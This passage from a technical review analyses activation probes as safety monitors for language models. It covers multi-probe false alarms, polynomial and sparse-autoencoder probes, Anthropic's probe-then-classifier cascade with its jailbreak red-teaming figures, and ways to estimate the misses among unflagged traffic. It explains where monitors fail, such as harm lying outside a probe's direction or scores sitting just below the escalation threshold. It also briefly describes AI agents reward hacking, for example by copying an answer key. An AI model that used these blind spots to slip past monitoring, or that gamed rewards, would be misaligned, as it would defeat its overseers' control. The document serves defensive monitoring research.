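| Sparse-autoencoder probe, 1,000 features | Weighted sum of each feature's maximum over tokens | 4.1 million | Evidence scattered over tokens and directions |

All five are tiny compared with a language model of 8 billion parameters, so the compute needed to run them is rarely a reason to choose one over another. However, the sparse autoencoder must be trained before anyone can build a probe on it, and that training takes a lot of compute.

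### Several linear probes and their false alarms

The simplest extension runs K linear probes and raises an alarm if any score exceeds its threshold. In the earlier example with two types of harm, a single probe caught 3% of the rare type, while two probes caught 92%.

The rule still cannot flag a harmful activation that lies on the straight line between two benign ones without also flagging at least one of them. Each linear probe clears the activations on one side of a flat boundary, so the activations that all the probes clear form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents. Any activation on the straight line between two points in that region is also in it.

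Each added probe also creates another chance of a false alarm. If K probes make independent errors and each flags 1% of benign inputs, together they flag

1 − 0.99ᴷ

For K = 16, the formula gives a false-alarm rate of 15%. On a service with a million benign requests a day, false alarms would rise from 10,000 to about 149,000. For the 55 probes that Shah and colleagues trained, the formula gives 42%, but the true rate would probably be much lower because the probes' directions were very similar.

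Each of 16 independent probes may flag only about one benign prompt in 1,600 if their combined false-positive rate is to return to 1%. If benign scores follow a bell curve, each threshold must rise from 2.33 to 3.23 standard deviations above the benign mean. A probe's recall then falls from 95% to 78% on harmful requests whose scores average four standard deviations above the benign mean, and from 37% to 11% on those that average two. Adding probes for rare types of harm therefore lowers recall on common types, especially for requests that score closer to the benign mean.

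Real probes rarely make independent errors, but an operator doesn't need to know the correlation to set a threshold. The operator can put the scores on a common scale, take the highest score for each benign prompt, and choose the threshold that 1% of those prompts exceed. Karne's tests of monitor pairs used a combined limit of this kind.

### Sixteen probes trained together

A developer whose data are labelled by category can train one probe per category. Without such labels, the training method has to decide which probe should catch which example. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, uses a method that assigns each harmful token to one of 16 probes, and only that probe has to detect it. All 16 probes must classify a benign token as benign.

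For example, suppose three probes give a token scores of −3, 0.5 and −2. The target score in training is −1 or lower for benign tokens and 1 or higher for harmful ones. If the token is benign, only the second probe misses the target, by 1.5. If the token is harmful and assigned to the second probe, that probe misses by 0.5 and the other two are not penalised. Each probe can therefore specialise in some of the harmful tokens.

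The study's main version is also non-linear. Before any probe scores the activation h, a shared layer converts it into features, ReLU(Eh + e), where E is a matrix, e is a vector and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The researchers compared four detectors: one linear probe, one non-linear probe, 16 linear probes and 16 non-linear probes.

They used the detectors to train language models, adjusting each model until the probes scored its activations as safe and refitting the probes along the way. They measured how harmful the model's replies were and how much general ability it kept. The four detectors gave similar trade-offs between harmlessness and ability. On Mistral 7B, changing the number of non-linear probes from 1 to 64 made little difference, and a single linear probe did about as well. Before this training, one linear probe and 16 non-linear ones also separated harmful from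 benign activations about equally well.

The 16 non-linear probes did better than the single linear probe when the researchers compared the least harmful version of each model that kept 95% of its ability. On 40 harmful prompts, replies from the Llama model trained with 16 probes had an average harm score of 0.05 out of 1, compared with 0.22 for the one trained with a single probe. But when the researchers retrained the probes from scratch after every update, the order reversed, with 0.22 for the 16 probes and 0.10 for the single one. A test this small gives little reason to prefer either method.

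In the honesty experiment, Qwen3-14B avoided contradicting its own stated beliefs on 47% of 100 test prompts before training. Training with one linear probe raised this to 63%, compared with 70% for 16 non-linear probes and 75% for 16 linear ones. Using more probes may have helped, but the non-linear features did not. These experiments measure how well a probe works as a training signal, which is only indirect evidence about which requests a monitor would miss.

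### Subspace and polynomial probes

A subspace probe projects the activation onto several directions, the rows of a matrix A, and classifies the resulting numbers. If a linear classifier combines them, the result is still a single-direction probe, as with Kumar's five components. The score therefore has to combine them non-linearly, for example through their squared length:

s = ‖Ah‖² + b

This formula handles the earlier example, in which a prompt is harmful when exactly one of two features is present. With A = (1, −1) and b = 0, the harmful activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 1, while the benign ones, (0, 0) and (1, 1), score 0. It also detects harmful activations that spread more widely than benign ones. But the score always rises as the projection gets longer, so it can't flag harmful activations that lie closer to the centre than benign ones.

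A polynomial probe adds powers of projections, with weights that can be positive or negative. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built one called a truncated polynomial classifier. It starts with an ordinary linear score and adds a term for each degree k from 2 to 5:

Tₖ(h) = λ₁(u₁·h)ᵏ + … + λ₆₄(u₆₄·h)ᵏ

Each degree has its own 64 directions u and weights λ. Squaring a projection multiplies the activation's entries in pairs, so T₂ can respond to pairs of features. Likewise, T₃ can respond to groups of three, and higher degrees to larger groups.

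Training proceeds one degree at a time. Logistic regression fits the linear score, which then stays fixed while T₂ is trained to improve the predictions. T₂ stays fixed while T₃ is trained, and so on up to T₅. Each partial sum is a working probe, so an operator can stop at any degree.

The same structure lets the monitor use more computation only on unclear cases. It converts the linear score into a probability of harm and stops if the probability is at most τ or at least 1 − τ. Otherwise it adds the next term and checks again. Suppose τ = 0.1. A prompt with a linear score of −4 has a probability of 0.02, so the monitor clears it without computing any more terms. A prompt with a score of −0.5 has a probability of 0.38, so the monitor adds T₂ = 1.2, which raises the probability to 0.67. That is still unclear, so it adds T₃ = 2, which raises the probability to 0.94, and flags the prompt without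 computing the last two terms.

On Gemma-3-27B, this procedure often matched the full polynomial with only slightly more weights per prompt than the linear probe. But it can't correct the linear probe's most confident misses, because it treats a harmful request with a linear score of −4 like a benign one, regardless of what the higher terms would have added. In the example with two types of harm, most requests of the rare type score like benign prompts, so they would leave the process at the same point. To catch these requests, the monitor would have to compute every term for every prompt, which on Gemma means using 1.4 million weights instead of 5,377.

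### Gains on WildGuardMix

Oldfield and colleagues compared the designs on WildGuardMix, a dataset of about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many written to get past safeguards. Every probe used the mean activation over the prompt. The table gives F1 scores in percent for the full polynomial and three alternatives. The neural network had about as many weights as the polynomial.

| Model | Linear | Subspace | Neural network | Polynomial | Polynomial minus linear |
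|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 | +0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 | +0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 | +1.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 | +1.24 |

The choice of layer affects scores about as much as the switch from a linear to a polynomial probe. The Llama row comes from layer 16, the better of two layers in the main experiment. In a wider search, both probes did best on validation data at layer 12. At that layer, the polynomial probe beat the linear one by only 0.16 points on the test set. On Gemma, replacing the linear probe with the polynomial at layer 40 raised F1 by 1.64 points, but moving the linear probe to layer 32 raised it by 1.17. Some of the apparent benefit of extra directions can therefore come from testing the linear probe at a poor layer.

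The polynomial probe's advantage was much larger than average for some categories of harm. At layer 40 of Gemma, it was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information and on those about stereotypes and discrimination. We would expect this if the linear direction fitted the common types of harm and missed some rarer ones. Privacy was also the category whose direction differed most from the others in Maruyama and Pace's study of Olmo. However, each category contains only part of a small test set, and accuracy at one threshold can rise just because a probe flags more prompts.

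The results on other datasets are harder to explain by a looser threshold. Without retraining, the polynomial caught 82.2% of toxic prompts in ToxicChat and flagged 8.0% of the permitted ones, compared with 78.7% and 12.5% for the linear probe. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the polynomial had 90.0% recall and a 32.0% false-positive rate, compared with 85.4% and 32.6% for the linear probe. The polynomial did better on both measures in both datasets, which is good evidence that its decision boundary was more useful at the layer tested. But these false-positive rates are far above 1%, and Oldfield and colleagues ran this test only at layer 40 of Gemma, where the linear probe was relatively weak.

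Oldfield and colleagues also tried polynomials with one direction per degree instead of 64. These often did no better than the linear probe, and the researchers recommend at least about 32 directions per degree. The gain therefore doesn't seem to come from one missing direction that a developer could find and add.

### Neural networks and small training sets

A small neural network computes

s = v·ReLU(Wh + c) + b

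Each row of W is a direction, and each entry of c sets the point at which that direction starts to affect the score. With enough rows, the network can approximate almost any boundary, including one around a harmful group that lies between two benign ones. It can also fit accidental patterns in the training data.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) used probes on six chat models to predict whether Llama Guard 3 would label a model's reply unsafe. The probes read activations averaged over the reply. The table gives average AUROCs in percent, for one layer and for the activations of all layers joined into one long vector.

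| Dataset | Linear, one layer | Network, one layer | Linear, all layers | Network, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 96.5 | 92.5 | 96.1 | 84.7 |
| ToxicChat | 88.6 | 83.5 | 89.2 | 72.9 |

The network did worse than the linear probe at one layer, and its score fell further when it received more inputs. Too little training data is a likely cause. Each probe had 600 training prompts, and only 2% to 12% of the models' replies to BeaverTails were unsafe, so a training set contained roughly 12 to 73 unsafe examples. Oldfield and colleagues trained their networks on about 69,000 prompts. A linear probe on all layers also has many more weights than examples, but it can only draw a flat boundary. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a much larger set of deceptive and honest replies and found that small networks beat linear probes on Kimi K3.

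Bakker and Louizos also tested attention pooling, which did about as well as a plain mean on ordinary activations. They then replaced each activation with its angles to the activations for 600 reference prompts, a representation meant to let one probe work on several models. Attention pooling did clearly worse than a mean on this representation, even after they adjusted training for the shortage of unsafe examples. By contrast, in Google's tests on very long prompts, averaging made probes miss nearly all of the attacks. Replies are much shorter, and signs of harm may be spread over many of their tokens, so a mean may lose little. Attention pooling also has to learn which tokens matter from the same few unsafe examples.

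### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. Each direction has a feature, a number that is zero for most tokens:

fⱼ(h) = eⱼ·h + cⱼ if this exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise

Training needs no harm labels, and researchers hope each feature will correspond to a recognisable concept. A probe then takes the features as inputs instead of the raw activation.

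Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested this at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o. Their autoencoder had about 512,000 features, of which 64 were active on a typical token, and was initially trained on 136 billion tokens. They took each feature's highest value across all tokens in each passage, kept the 1,000 features whose average highest values differed most between the classes, and trained a logistic regression on them.

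They compared this autoencoder probe with a plain linear probe on the last token and with prompted probing. Prompted probing adds a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?", much as David and Fomin added an instruction. The tasks were detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. Both methods generally beat the plain probe, except that the autoencoder probe did worse on film reviews when training examples were scarce. Prompted probing helped most when there were few examples, and the two methods performed similarly when there were many. Combining the two methods added little.

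Much of the autoencoder's advantage seems to come from pooling. Tillman and Mossing also trained probes on eⱼ·h + cⱼ without the threshold, and these did about as well. At a single token, a weighted sum of these values is another single-direction probe. But when each feature's maximum is taken over all tokens, different features can peak at different tokens, so the probe can combine evidence from several directions across the passage. Taking the maximum of each coordinate of the raw activations did not help the plain probe. A more informative baseline would take the highest score of one trained direction over all tokens.

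The autoencoder probe was also less reliable on unfamiliar data. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and did a similar test with chat conversations and other text. Among probes that did equally well on familiar data, the autoencoder probe did worse than the plain probe on unfamiliar data in two of four cases. Prompted probing matched or beat the plain probe in all four.

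David and Fomin's later results also support prompted probing, but the evidence for sparse features remains weaker. The non-linear probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* also use sparse features, although the researchers trained those features on labelled data. Before the models were fine-tuned, these probes detected harm about as well as a linear probe.

### Comparing probes fairly

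A researcher can attribute a gain to extra directions only if the probes being compared have the same training data, layer, pooling rule and combined false-positive rate. Oldfield and colleagues matched the first three at layer 40 of Gemma, but they used a probability threshold of 0.5 for every prompt, which gives different probes different false-positive rates. Tillman and Mossing's autoencoder probe used a different pooling rule from the plain probe. Bakker and Louizos matched the data, layer and pooling rule in their single-layer comparison, but they had too few unsafe examples to show how well a network could perform with more.

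The test prompts should also come from a different source than the training prompts, because extra weights can fit quirks that both sets share. On Qwen3-30B, the polynomial beat the linear probe by 1.85 points of F1 on prompts held back from the training set, but by only 0.04 on the separate test set. For Llama-3.2-3B at layer 12, the advantage shrank from 1.73 points to 0.16. But it grew from 0.51 to 0.83 on Gemma and from 0.76 to 1.35 on gpt-oss, so the polynomial's advantage isn't always due to shared quirks.

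A stronger version of the Gemma experiment would use layer 32, where the linear probe did better, and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of the same benign prompts. If the polynomial probe still caught many more privacy and discrimination requests, neither a poor layer nor a looser threshold could explain the difference.

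## Activation probes as safeguards in deployed systems

The consequences of missing a harmful request depend on how the system uses the probe's score. If the probe is the only safeguard, the model responds to a harmful request that scores below the threshold as it would without the probe. Other systems use the probe to choose which conversations a stronger classifier examines, or combine its score with other evidence.

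### The cost of a miss in each role

A probe that acts alone needs a strict threshold, because every false alarm blocks a user. The system's recall is then the probe's recall at that threshold.

A first filter can use a looser threshold, because a false alarm only costs a second check. Kramár and colleagues trace this design, known as a cascade, to a 2001 object detector by Viola and Jones, whose cheap first layer quickly rejected most negative examples. But the second stage never receives the requests that the first stage clears. If the probe escalates a share r₁ of harmful requests and the reviewer catches a share r₂ of those, the cascade's recall is

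r₁ × r₂

If the probe's recall is r₁ = 80% and the reviewer's recall on the cases it flags is r₂ = 95%, the cascade's recall is 76%. A perfect reviewer would raise it only to 80%, so the cascade's recall can't exceed the probe's.

The relevant measure of a first filter is therefore its recall at an escalation rate the operator can handle. For Karne's 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording, raising the linear probe's allowed false-positive rate from 1% to 10% would raise the upper limit on its recall from 22% to 69%.

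A looser threshold helps less when the harm lies mostly outside the probe's direction. In the earlier example with two types of harm, raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 10% increases the difference-of-means probe's recall on the rare type from 3% to only 20%, so 80% of those cases would still never reach the reviewer.

When several detectors examine every request, a miss by the probe matters only if the others miss the request too. Suppose the probe misses 20% of harmful requests and a text classifier misses 10%. If their errors are independent, 2% of harmful requests get past both. If the probe misses every request that the classifier misses, 10% get past both, and the probe adds nothing to recall. This arrangement also takes more compute than a cascade, because the text classifier runs on all traffic.

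### Anthropic's probe-first classifier

Anthropic's system combines the last two roles. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe that monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe uses Claude's own activations while Claude generates the reply. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is then a weighted sum:

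final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A low probe score can therefore cause the system to miss a harmful exchange even after escalating it. Suppose the system escalated exchanges with a probe score above −3 to the classifier and refused those with a final score above 0. It would escalate an exchange with a probe score of −2.5. If the classifier score were 2.5, the final score would be −0.25, and the system would send the reply.

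The paper gives most detail about a probe on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4. It joined the activations from all L layers into one vector, so its score at each token was

s = w₁·h₁ + … + w_L·h_L + b

This probe still uses a single direction, but that direction spans the activations of every layer. A change that raises one layer's contribution to the score and lowers another's by the same amount leaves the score unchanged. Probes that used fewer layers consistently missed more attacks.

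Each training exchange has a single label, even if it begins harmlessly and turns harmful later. To handle this, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over windows of 16 tokens and weighted the loss at each position t in proportion to e^(s̄ₜ), where s̄ₜ is the averaged score. For example, if the averaged scores at three positions are −4, −4 and 3, the third position gets 99.8% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, treating the opening as harmless then adds almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless exchange, the weighting concentrates the loss on the most confident false alarm.

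Cunningham and colleagues tested this probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to obtain weapons information. They compared it with a small text classifier and one based on Haiku 4.5, setting each to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe, fewer than against the small classifier and slightly more than against the Haiku-based one. However, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the text classifiers.

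The 1.4% attack success rate may differ from the probe's miss rate. An attack counted as successful only if Claude's reply was harmful and the probe never flagged it, so attacks that Claude refused counted as failures. A flag at any point in the reply, even a late one, also counted as a successful defence. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the success rate too low.

The table compares the production system with three earlier designs and lists compute relative to the oldest one. A serious jailbreak is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

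| System | Compute | Serious jailbreaks found | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the clearest result. In the third design, the small first classifier accounted for about 77% of the compute, and the larger one processed about 10% of traffic. Replacing the first classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute leaves 23% of 27.8, or 6.4. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%, which reduces 6.4 to 3.5, the figure in the table.

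The probe did not reduce refusals compared with the third design. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% increase in refusals that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported for the original system, which also took 23.7% more compute to run. But Anthropic's later version of that design refused 0.073% of production queries, so most of the improvement came before the probe.

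The evidence that the probe made the system harder to jailbreak is also weak. Red-teamers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At the third design's rate, we would expect 1.7, and one or none would occur by chance about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest design's rate, one or none would occur about 12% of the time. The red-teaming shows that serious jailbreaks were hard to find, since an estimated 1,736 hours of work produced only one, and no attack answered all eight questions in the required detail.

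Cunningham and colleagues measured the production figures in a shadow deployment on a month of real traffic. The 0.05% refusal rate counts all refusals, correct or not, so at most 0.05% of queries were wrongly refused. The rate doesn't measure how much harm the system missed. The probe alone cleared 94.5% of the traffic, and the paper doesn't estimate how many of those exchanges were harmful.

### Estimating misses from unflagged traffic

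An operator can estimate how much a probe misses by reviewing a random sample of the sessions it did not flag. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI said in October 2026 that it uses probes as a first screen when monitoring its own AI agents and sends a random 5% of the activity the probes clear for further review.

To see how much we can learn from such a sample, suppose a service has a million sessions, 1,000 of them harmful, and a probe with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

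| Sessions | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 989,010 | 989,210 |
| Expected in a 5% sample of the unflagged | 10 | 49,450 | 49,460 |

The operator doesn't know that there were 200 misses. If the reviewer finds m harmful sessions in the sample, the operator estimates m/0.05 = 20m misses in all. Reviewing the flagged sessions gives the other number needed, the 800 correct alarms, so the estimated recall is

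800 / (800 + 20m)

With m = 10, this gives the correct recall of 80%, but the sample could easily have contained 6 or 15 harmful sessions. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, a count of 10 gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 18.4 for the expected number. That corresponds to between 96 and 368 misses overall, and to a recall of roughly 68% to 89%. A 20% sample with 40 harmful sessions would narrow the recall range to about 75% to 85%, but the reviewer would have to read almost 200,000 sessions.

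These ranges hold only if the reviewer makes no mistakes, and even small errors can change the estimate more than chance does. A reviewer who recognises only 70% of harmful sessions would find about 7 of the 10 in the sample, raising the estimated recall to 85%. A reviewer who wrongly calls 0.1% of benign sessions harmful would add about 49 false findings to the 10 real ones, giving an estimate of nearly 1,200 misses and a recall of 40%. Checking every finding a second time would remove most of the false ones and involve only about 60 sessions, but finding the harmful sessions that the reviewer overlooked is much harder.

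A random sample can also fail to reveal that the probe misses an entire type of harm. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 harmful sessions belong to a type that the probe never flags. The 5% sample contains 2.5 of them on average and has an 8% chance of containing none. Operators can supplement the sample with test requests of each known type. With 200 test requests, a measured recall of 80% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. But these tests can't reveal types of harm that nobody thought to include.

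Reviewing more sessions with scores just below the threshold can make the estimate more precise. Suppose the highest-scoring tenth of the unflagged sessions contains 150 of the 200 misses. If the operator takes half of the 49,460 reviews from that tenth and half from the rest, the standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from 62 to 47. Each miss found in the top tenth then counts as about 4, because the operator reviewed about 1 in 4 of those sessions, and each miss found in the rest counts as about 36, because the operator reviewed about 1 in 36. The operator should still sample the lower-scoring sessions, because harm at right angles to the probe's direction produces ordinary scores and many of those misses will be far below the threshold.

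Sampling would be practical in a system like Anthropic's. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would escalate 55,000 and clear 945,000. Running the second classifier on 5% of the cleared exchanges would add about 47,000 checks and raise compute from 3.5% to about 6.5% of the oldest design's, still far below the 27.8% used by the system without a probe. But the second classifier also misses some harmful exchanges, so a stronger model or a person would need to review part of the sample.

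### When a probe needs rechecking

Operators can't rely on the number of alarms to warn them that a probe has stopped working. In the example above, if recall fell from 80% to 40%, the number of flagged sessions would fall from 10,790 to 10,390, a drop of less than 4% that ordinary changes in traffic could easily hide. Operators therefore need to remeasure recall whenever something that affects the activations or scores changes.

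Updating a model can make an existing probe less effective. The probe applies a fixed weight to each number in the activation, and further training can change what those numbers represent. Some probes transfer well between related models, but a harm direction from the base Gemma-3 model caught far fewer harmful prompts in the instruction-tuned version than a direction fitted to that version did.

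Numerical settings can change the activations even when the model's weights stay the same. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 equals 100, because each sum rounds down to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) equals 101. On graphics processors, the order often depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. Lower-precision number formats round more coarsely.

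Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, studied 768 probes for three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, training each probe with one batch size and number format and testing it with others. At the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of the probes' verdicts changed, and accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points. Accuracy understated the changes because verdicts that became correct offset some that became incorrect.

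Probe verdicts changed more often while the model was generating text, at a rate of 2.8%, almost entirely because the text itself changed. Where the tokens matched, 0.12% to 0.15% of verdicts changed, compared with 12.9% where they had diverged. A tiny rounding difference can make the model choose a different token, and every later token then depends on that choice. In a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size led to a different token in 25% of cases by the 20th generated token. In a 32-bit format, changing the batch size never changed the generated tokens.

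Numerical noise is therefore a small problem for probes that score prompts, but it makes individual results hard to reproduce for probes that score replies. An investigator who reruns a flagged session may get a different reply with a different score, so the operator should store the original reply and score. Khatri's probes detected sentiment and spam, and the rates may differ for a harm monitor, whose threshold lies far in the tail of the benign scores.

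Software bugs can do more damage than rounding. During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could let harmful requests through even when the classifier worked. A recheck should therefore send test requests through the complete deployed system, because testing the probe on stored activations would not reveal such bugs.

Changes in traffic affect a probe's false-positive rate as well as its recall, because a threshold chosen on one collection of benign prompts often fails on another. If benign scores follow a bell curve and their average rises by 0.3 standard deviations, a threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts will flag 2.1%. New users, new languages or longer documents could cause such a shift. Raising the threshold restores the false-positive rate but lowers recall, so operators need to measure both again.

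Some inputs can also lower a probe's score without removing the harm. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* reports a similar worry about training a model on a probe's signal.

### The case for using probes

Despite these limits, probes make it practical to monitor all traffic. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters. An operator that lacks the compute to run a text classifier on every exchange can still run a probe on all of them and use the classifier on only a few percent.

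The probe's score is also available almost immediately. The model computes the activations before it produces each token, so the system can stop a harmful reply partway through. A reviewer that reads only finished conversations can't do this.

Probes may also detect signals that a text classifier misses. Cunningham and colleagues found that averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone, and more than a pair of text classifiers that needed more compute. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier also ranked the attacks less similarly than the two text classifiers did. The researchers chose the weights for each average using the test data, which could exaggerate the gains, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier.

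This doesn't prove that the extra signal was absent from the text. The probe used the activations of a different model, which may have extracted information from the text that the classifier missed. Hollinsworth and colleagues' comparison of true and false denials of a hidden goal is better evidence, because both models gave the same denial and the researchers had removed the models' reasoning.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) says that its probes catch cases of reward hacking by AI agents that language models miss when reading the agents' written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by copying an answer key. Goodfire found a difference-of-means direction for it from simple synthetic code examples. Goodfire sells tools for examining models' internals, so this is a vendor's account of its own method.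 The result also doesn't show how many cases both the probes and the language models missed.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* makes a similar claim about cost. It says that probes detected personal information in the traffic of Rakuten's AI agents about as well as language models used as judges, and were far cheaper. It also says that probes on sparse-autoencoder features transferred from synthetic to real data much better than other probes did. By contrast, Tillman and Mossing's results on unfamiliar data were mixed. Personal information often has a recognisable form, such as a phone number, so success in detecting it is only limited evidence that probes can detect harmful intent.

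### What a claim of adequate coverage should report

A high AUROC or a low refusal rate isn't enough to show that a probe covers the harms it is meant to detect. Someone who makes that claim should report:

- **What happens to unflagged sessions.** Readers need to know whether another detector examines them, and the recall of the complete system as well as the probe's own.
- **Recall at the threshold in use, with a confidence interval.** This should cover each category of harm separately, as well as indirect wording and requests that the model is willing to answer.
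- **False positives on two kinds of benign traffic.** Ordinary requests determine most of the workload, while harmless requests that resemble harmful ones show whom the false alarms affect.
- **How reviewers looked for misses.** The report should give the number of unflagged sessions they read, how the operator selected them, and how often the reviewers themselves make mistakes.
- **What the rest of the activation adds.** The report should give the extra recall of a predictor that also receives the orthogonal complement.
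- **The exact configuration and the date of the last test.** This includes the model version, layers, tokens, pooling rule, number format and threshold, along with the changes that will trigger a new test.
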